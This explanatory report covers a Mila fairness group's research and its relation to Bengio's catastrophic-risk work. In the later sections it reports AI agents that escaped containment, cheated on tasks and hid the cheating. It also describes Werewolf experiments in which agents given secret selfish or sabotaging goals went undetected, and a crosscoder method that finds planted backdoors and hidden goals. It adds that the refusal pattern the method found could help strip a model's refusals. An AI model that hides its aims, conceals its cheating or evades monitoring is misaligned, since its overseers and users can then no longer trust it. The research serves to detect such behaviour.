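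The team surveyed 100 influential papers that cite the dataset, and about half mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, often as if it were unavoidable. Some of the trade-off is unavoidable, because a model can't both explain how to kill someone and refuse to, but refusing to discuss a contract protects nobody. The audit also partly tests Farnadi's earlier argument about cascading disparities by checking whether skewed data leads to unequal safety behaviour.

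### Removing stereotypes from a model

Developers can also edit a model after training. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2025) introduces one way to do this, Fairness-Aware Concept Unlearning (FACU), and tests whether it makes a model's decisions fairer.

The method starts from questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the options. Across such questions, Llama 3.1 gave the stereotypical option 78% of the probability on average and the other 22%, a gap of 0.56. Ordinary unlearning pushes the first number down and the second up, but nothing tells it to stop when they are equal. FACU adds a term that does. It minimises

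L = −λ₁ L_unlearn + λ₂ L_learn + λ₃ L_gap + λ₄ L_norm

L_unlearn and L_learn are the negative log-probabilities of the stereotypical and the opposite answer. Subtracting L_unlearn makes the stereotypical answer less likely, and adding L_learn makes the opposite answer more likely. L_gap is the squared difference between the two probabilities, so it penalises the model whichever answer is more likely. L_norm penalises changes in how the model responds to neutral prompts, and the λs weight each term.

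| Stereotype gap | Before | Ordinary unlearning | FACU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.61 | 1.00 (reversed) | 0.09 |
| Phi-3 Mini 3.8B | 0.42 | 0.98 (reversed) | 0.03 |

Ordinary unlearning made Gemma and Phi biased in the opposite direction, while FACU nearly closed the gap in all three models. FACU also reduced gender bias on two benchmarks not used in its training.

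The team then rewrote records about real people as text and fine-tuned each model on each dataset to predict employment, high income or credit risk. They compared the results for men and women on three fairness measures. Applying FACU before fine-tuning reduced the disparity in 23 of 27 comparisons, but often only slightly. On the income data, FACU had removed about nine tenths of Llama's stereotype gap, yet the gap between the shares of men and women that Llama predicted to be high earners fell only from 30.8 percentage points to 30.3. On the credit data, Llama's equivalent gap more than doubled, from 5.0 points to 11.8.

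Arzaghi and colleagues report a statistically significant improvement in demographic parity (p = 0.019). The p-value comes from a sign test, which uses only the number of comparisons that improved (eight of nine), not the size of the improvements. The nine comparisons come from three models and three datasets, so they aren't really independent.

The small effect on income is unsurprising, because fine-tuning trains a model to match the records. If more men than women in the records have high incomes, an accurate model will predict that pattern, regardless of what it previously associated with the word "women".

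Combining FACU with counterfactual data augmentation, which adds a copy of each training record with the gender switched, produced a larger improvement. With a simple classifier trained on a frozen Llama's internal representations of the employment records, the combination reduced the parity gap from 8.4 points to 1.4. FACU alone reduced it to 7.1 and augmentation alone to 8.0. With a fine-tuned Llama, the combination barely changed the gap (5.1 to 5.0).

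So removing stereotypes seems to be a good way to reduce representational harm but a weak, unreliable way to make decisions fairer. The experiments also cover only two genders and tabular data, and results in English may not hold in other languages. *Multilingual Amnesia*, which is on Farnadi's publication list at Mila, studied unlearning in ten languages and found it generally more stable in those with plenty of training data.

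### What AI agents reveal about their users

The group uses contextual integrity for cases where an AI assistant could reveal information a user gave it, such as when someone shares their medical history and then has the assistant write to their landlord. Differential privacy doesn't help here because it protects the records a model trained on. Contextual integrity, a theory from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, holds that a disclosure violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from, so a diagnosis may go to a doctor but not to a loan officer.

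Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Loose Lips*, tested this with pairs of AI agents. They used ten invented people, each with about 147 personal facts, and 49 tasks, such as negotiating with a landlord. One agent represented a person and started the conversation. The other played the other party, such as the landlord, and had a different person's facts in memory. Pairing each of the ten people with the other nine on every task gave 4,410 dialogues, which the team ran with seven models as the first agent and five as the second.

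They measured how many of the task's necessary facts the first agent shared, and how many inappropriate facts it stated in full. These are averages for six-turn conversations. The "Thinking" models write out their reasoning before replying.

| First agent | Necessary facts shared | Inappropriate facts leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.7% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.8% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3 8B Thinking | 33.0% | 2.2% |
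| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.6% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 37.7% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 39.8% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 40.5% | 4.0% |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that more capable models leak more and that this is a structural feature of current agents. "Capable" here means sharing what the task needs, not being larger, since the two smallest models leaked the most. The link isn't perfect, though, as Llama 3.1 70B shared more of the necessary facts than either version of Qwen3 8B but leaked less.

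Instructions also affected leakage. Telling the agents to respect contextual integrity reportedly cut it by about 61% on average, with almost no loss of necessary facts. If so, the link appears to be a default that instructions can change. But that average is hard to reconcile with the appendix, where the same instruction cut leakage by 43% for Qwen3 4B Thinking and 16% for Qwen3 8B Thinking, and slightly raised it for Llama 3.1 8B. Telling agents to put the task first increased leakage by 39%.

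The team also reports that leakage rises up to threefold in longer conversations. The threefold rise occurred in Qwen3 4B Thinking without privacy instructions, where leakage went from about 1.6% at one turn to 4.9% at six. Qwen3 8B Thinking leaked no more over six turns than over one.

None of these models was near the frontier by the time the paper appeared in October 2026, and a more capable model might be better at telling what it may share. *IDP-Bench*, another paper on Farnadi's list at Mila, provides some evidence for this. It tested eight open models on situations where one person's data exposes someone else, and larger models were better at judging whether sharing was appropriate. However, judging a disclosure in a quiz is easier than holding back in conversation. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, a position paper on the same list, argues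 against seeking one privacy tool for every setting and recommends building models for specific applications.

### Automated judges and better audits

*Loose Lips* also relied on language models for its measurements. Qwen3-8B, one of the models under test, identified which facts a message had revealed. GPT-5 labelled which facts were appropriate to share, using three personas with different attitudes to privacy. The study did not ask real people whether they would mind these facts being shared.

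The group has doubts about this practice, as the title of its 2025 paper *Neither Valid Nor Reliable? Investigating the Use of LLMs as Judges* suggests. A valid judge measures what it is supposed to measure, and a reliable one gives consistent results. A judge can be reliable without being valid. For example, the toxicity classifier in the Llama 2 audit was perfectly consistent but missed every harmful refusal.

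A later paper on Mila's list, *LLJ Cards*, argues that better prompts and bias corrections for language models used as judges don't solve a deeper problem, the lack of standard, transparent and reproducible ways to use them. It offers guidelines for designing and reporting such evaluations. Good reporting would let readers see when a judge was also one of the models being evaluated, though it wouldn't make the judge more accurate.

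The group's 2026 position paper *Auditing Is Not Evaluating*, also listed by Mila, extends the criticism to whole audits. A standard evaluation runs a fixed set of prompts, which can make a model look more robust than it is with users who adapt to its replies. The paper argues that an audit should also adapt to the model's replies, fit the context of use, stay within a budget and produce reliable evidence. It divides an audit into its scope, an "interactor" that engages with the model, an evaluator and an output.

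*Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks*, another of the group's studies, tried to extract training data that language models had memorised. Slightly changing the prompt, or using a smaller or earlier version of the model, yielded different data, so an auditor who used only one prompt and one version would underestimate how much could be extracted.

Audits can also fail for more mundane reasons. *Auditing the Audit*, a paper from outside Farnadi's group, checked five safety benchmarks on two open models, and none of the ten combinations produced a confirmed result. One fault it describes is software that extracts answers by matching text patterns and gets them wrong, a problem similar to counting every "I'm sorry" as a refusal.

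Computing time and labor may be the hardest requirement to meet. Sharma and colleagues used roughly 88,200 GPU-hours to generate their dialogues, and two people had to read each of 21,504 outputs for the Llama 2 audit. An audit that adapts to each reply could easily require more resources, and someone would have to repeat it for every new version of the model.

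## How fairness work relates to catastrophic-risk research at Mila

Mila's founder, Yoshua Bengio, has issued many warnings about human extinction from AI. Some people at Mila worry that such warnings draw money and researchers' time away from audits and other work on present harms.

### Bengio's turn to catastrophic risk

Mila had funding for research on catastrophic risk well before Bengio began warning the public about it. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, recommended a four-year grant of $2.4 million for technical work on the risks of advanced AI, including $1.6 million for Bengio and his co-investigators (*Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms*, 2017).

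Bengio says he spent years playing down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He writes in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that he changed his mind when ChatGPT came out and he realised how far AI had advanced. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI research (Fortune, 2023).

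On 28 March 2025, Yoshua Bengio stepped down as Mila's scientific director to spend more time on safety research and international governance. His new title is founder and scientific advisor (Mila, 2025), and he still supervises dozens of graduate students. Hugo Larochelle, who used to lead Google's AI research lab in Montreal, became scientific director that September, according to Mila.

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit for AI safety research. The Canadian Press (2025) reported that he is its president and scientific director. LawZero started with $30 million from donors and more than 15 researchers, according to Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025). LawZero says that Mila incubated it and is now its operating partner. In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised up to C$300 million more, according to LawZero (2026).

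LawZero's main project is "Scientist AI", which Bengio describes in *Introducing LawZero* as a system with no goals of its own. It would only estimate how likely a statement is to be true, given other statements. A developer could use it to check each action an ordinary AI agent proposes and block those likely to cause harm.

Bengio's public position has hardened since then. In September 2026 he addressed the UN Security Council about AI agents that had acted against instructions. In an October essay he urged people who prioritise safety to leave the leading AI companies. He acknowledged real reasons to stay, including access to information and resources, but said no company or country was ready to build such AI safely. The essay is also a recruitment pitch, since he tells readers that LawZero lacks people like them. That month he also joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international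 AI regulator, according to *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026).

### The case against making extinction a priority

In July 2023, three of Bengio's colleagues at Mila, Blake Richards, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar, publicly disagreed with this emphasis in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, written with Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google. They were responding to a statement, signed by many leading researchers, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They do not speak for Farnadi's group, and Farnadi does not appear to have taken a public position on existential risk.

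The essay challenges the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian, for example, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and is thought to have helped cause a mass extinction, even though many of the species that died out were probably more intelligent than plants. Richards and colleagues argue that one species eliminates another by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consumption, or by changing the environment.

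They think AI is not in a position to do any of these. It gets its power, chips and data centres from people, so an AI that killed everyone would cut off its own supplies unless mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories had all become fully automated. It can't hunt people unless someone gives it weapons of mass destruction. Its carbon emissions were tiny compared with those of construction or transport. They see each missing piece as a checkpoint, because people would have to build it and could notice the danger and stop.

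The weakest part of this argument is the claim that AI would preserve humanity because it needs us, much as we need plants for oxygen. We have cleared forests and driven plant species extinct despite that need. An AI that depended on human labour would need only enough workers to keep its machines running, so most people could still die or lose their freedom. It would also stop needing those workers once machines could do the work.

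Bengio answered many of the same objections in July 2024 in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, though he was not responding to this essay specifically. He argues that deals between two parties hold only when neither can be confident of defeating the other. He accepts that robotics lags behind other kinds of AI, but expects AI to help close the gap. A system as good as the best AI researchers could run as hundreds of thousands of copies and speed up its own improvement, and later robotics. An AI with the goal of surviving that no longer needed people would have a reason to get rid of anyone who could switch it off. It might have that goal because someone gave it to the system, or because survival helped it achieve another one.

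Events in 2026 have weakened the checkpoint argument. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio said that agents from leading companies had escaped containment to cheat on tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating. A checkpoint is useful only if people notice when they reach it and can stop. Agents that hide what they do make a checkpoint harder to notice, and companies find it harder to stop when they consider themselves locked in a race.

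However, these incidents happened on computers. Nobody has automated the whole supply chain from mine to data centre, so the essay is still right that AI can't maintain itself without people. This is a good reason to doubt that a self-interested AI would wipe us out next year, but a much weaker reason to think it never will. The argument also doesn't cover an AI that pursues some goal regardless of whether it survives. Such a system could use a biological weapon, which doesn't require an automated economy.

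The two sides also disagree about how to treat a small chance of an enormous loss. Richards and colleagues compare the case for prioritising extinction risk to Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss outweighs everything else at any probability above zero. Bengio replies that the probability isn't tiny and the loss needn't be infinite. He cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm.

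If the losses are finite, most of the disagreement is about the probability. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 400 million lives, whereas a one-in-a-million chance is an expected loss of 8,000. The first would justify making extinction risk a global priority, while the second would rank it below many ordinary causes of death, at least if we count only people alive today.

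Richards doesn't trust such numbers. In a September 2023 interview, he compared polling AI researchers to asking palaeontologists for probabilities on a dinosaur's colour when they have almost no evidence. Bengio agrees that expert polls aren't enough on their own to drive policy, but thinks they are an important signal. Richards also said that the evidence on AI resembled climate science in the 1970s, and that he would make safety a priority if it came to resemble climate science around 2000. The 2026 incidents are the kind of evidence that might persuade someone with this view, although they don't show how likely extinction is.

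The disagreement is narrower than the essay's title suggests. The essay accepts that AI could contribute to millions of deaths, for example if a military gave a flawed system control of nuclear weapons, and it supports some research on extinction. In the same round of interviews, Lajoie complained that when he doubted extinction, people brought up other terrible outcomes as if he had denied those too.

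### Whether warnings crowd out present harms

Even if Bengio is right about the risk, talking about it could have drawbacks. Richards and colleagues argue that governments can pass only so many laws, and that researchers and the public have limited attention. They fear that making extinction a priority would take effort away from work on biased decision systems, privacy, cybersecurity and workers' rights. Some policies could also conflict. For example, limits on the open release of models might keep dangerous systems out of circulation but could make it harder to promote transparency or prevent monopolies.

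Richards was more concrete in the interview. He said politicians remember only a few points from any meeting and will certainly remember extinction, leaving less room for a warning about using biased models for mortgage decisions.

Bengio says people have asked him to stop discussing catastrophic risk for this reason. He finds the request odd, since nobody tells climate campaigners to keep quiet for the sake of child labourers. He thinks the two camps should be allies because both want governments to regulate AI, and that fighting each other makes public oversight less likely. Lovely, who interviewed him, reports that he considers the choice between AI ethics and AI safety a false one.

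The climate comparison is limited because separate laws and agencies usually deal with climate change and child labour, whereas one AI bill may have to cover both bias and loss of control. But the critics agree that cooperation is possible. The three Mila researchers suggested that both camps ask politicians for audits of AI systems, more interpretable models and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

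In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether such warnings distract the public, using three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, as a source of immediate harms or as beneficial, and then rated their concern about different risks. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more.

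This is good evidence against the simplest form of the worry, that members of the public can't hold both concerns at once. It doesn't address Richards's point about politicians, who have to choose what goes into a bill. It also can't show what happens to grants or to students' choice of research topics, because survey participants can rate two risks as serious without having to divide a limited budget between them, as a funder must.

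The promise of up to C$300 million to LawZero shows how much public money catastrophic risk can now attract, but it is unclear whether the two governments would otherwise have spent it on fairness research, faster chips or something unrelated to AI. Bengio's change of job is also weak evidence that catastrophic-risk research takes resources from fairness work, since he mainly gave up administration. Mila still works on immediate harms under the name of safety. In July 2026, it and the non-profit ROOST released an early version of a tool to stop chatbots from encouraging young people to kill themselves (Mila, 2026).

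To find out whether displacement is happening, someone would have to compare grants, bills and research topics before and after 2023, and estimate what the trends would have been without the warnings.

### Research that could serve both

How attention and money are divided matters less if the same research helps with both kinds of harm. Some of Farnadi's recent work looks like catastrophic-risk research. *Even More Deception* (Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues, 2026), which she co-authored, studies what happens when one AI agent in a group secretly has a different goal.

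The agents played Werewolf, a game of hidden roles. Two of the eight players are werewolves, who try to kill someone each night. The other six form the village team, with four ordinary villagers, a Seer who learns one player's role each night, and a Doctor who protects one player each night. Each day, everyone debates and votes to expel a player. The village wins if it expels both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they make up at least half of the remaining players.

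In some games, the researchers told one agent to care only about its own survival, or to help the opposing side win. They ran 30 games for each combination of four models, four roles and three goals, including the normal one. The village won about 71% of games when every agent had the normal goal. A selfish agent on the village team reduced this by about 14 percentage points on average, and an agent helping the other side reduced it by as much as 57 points when it played the Seer.

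The results for saboteurs are much firmer than those for selfish agents, few of which were statistically significant. For example, with Llama 3.3 as the Doctor, the village won 67% of normal games and 40% of games with a selfish Doctor, but with only 30 games each, the 95% confidence intervals (49–81% and 25–58%) overlap. The change in behaviour was clearer, as when Qwen 3.5 played the Doctor and protected itself 6% of the time with the normal goal and 38% with the selfish one.

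The agents' private reasoning fell into distinct groups according to their goals, but their public messages looked much the same. Other players mostly failed to identify the altered agent, even when the researchers asked them to look for one. This suggests that reading an agent's reasoning is a better way to catch it than reading its messages, as long as the reasoning is available and honest. But the groups may be distinct partly because agents repeated their instructions in their reasoning. The team also compared numerical summaries of the messages rather than analysing their content, so a careful reader might notice differences that this comparison missed.

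The researchers assigned the wrong goals, so the experiment shows what an agent with such a goal can do, but not how often agents acquire one on their own. It also doesn't measure unfairness between social groups. It is still relevant to people who rely on agents, because an agent negotiating for a tenant could secretly favour the landlord and still produce a perfectly polite transcript. *Loose Lips* has already shown that agents in such negotiations leak their users' private information.

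*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) improves on the crosscoder, a tool that compares the inside of a model before and after fine-tuning to find what has changed. Farnadi and Negar Rostamzadeh co-wrote both this paper and the earlier one on cascading disparities.

A model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers. A crosscoder learns a dictionary of patterns that recur in these lists, and uses a few patterns at a time to reconstruct the lists from the original and fine-tuned versions of the model. A pattern that is much stronger in the fine-tuned version is a clue to what changed. But when the fine-tuning is narrow, most of the lists barely change, so an ordinary crosscoder uses its few patterns to reconstruct what the two versions have in common.

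Delta-Crosscoder reserves 80% of the dictionary for differences and adds a penalty to its training:

L_Δ = ‖(*b* − *a*) − (W_ft − W_base)*z*‖²

Here *a* and *b* are the lists from the original and fine-tuned versions, *z* gives the strength of each reserved pattern, and W_base and W_ft convert the patterns back into each version's numbers. The penalty is small only if the reserved patterns explain the gap between the versions. The team also ran each version's replies through both versions to make the gap easier to see.

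They tested it on ten models in which researchers had planted a known change. Two had false beliefs, one was hiding a secret word, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on strings of numbers. The other six had learned to misbehave more generally after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to do extreme sports. To check whether a pattern caused the behaviour, the team strengthened or weakened it while the model replied. For example, when they strengthened the pattern for a false belief about baking, even the original model agreed that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F.

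Delta-Crosscoder found a relevant pattern in all ten models, while earlier crosscoders found one in four to six. Its effects were weakest for the model with a preference for cats. A rival method that lets an AI agent question the model did better on that model and about equally well on the others.

Kassem and colleagues say the method had no false positives across the ten models, but they count a failure to find the planted change as a false positive, when it is a miss. Their better test compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1, and no pattern stood out, but this test is easy because the copies have no differences to find. Comparing a model before and after harmless fine-tuning would be more informative, because it would test whether an auditor mistakes a harmless change for a dangerous one. The test models are also small, with at most nine billion parameters, and the team knew what to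 look for.

The most useful result for fairness research is a pattern linked to refusals, which the method found in the misbehaving models. Strengthening it made them refuse even harmless requests, and weakening it made them answer harmful ones. An auditor could check whether a pattern like this is more active when a harmless prompt mentions Mohammed than when it mentions John, which might help explain the unequal refusals in Llama 2. The paper doesn't include this test. Knowing the pattern could also help someone remove a model's refusals.

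Farnadi's recent work also includes a workshop on fairness in alignment and agentic systems. This shows that she sees a connection between the fields, but not that methods transfer between them.

Bengio lists algorithmic bias, misuse and loss of control among the dangers that LawZero's research should reduce. But a guardrail that checks one action at a time may miss discrimination. A model's refusal of one customer's request can look reasonable until you see that it accepts the same request from customers with different names.

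The two kinds of research also share some funders. Open Philanthropy partly funded Delta-Crosscoder and separately recommended $2 million over two years for Mila's AI safety research. IVADO, a Montreal research consortium, helped fund the Werewolf study. Bengio co-leads IVADO's research group on AI safety and alignment, according to its *Yoshua Bengio to Take Over as Special Advisor and Founding Scientific Director* (2025). Despite the shared funders, there is no sign so far of a joint project between Farnadi's group and LawZero.
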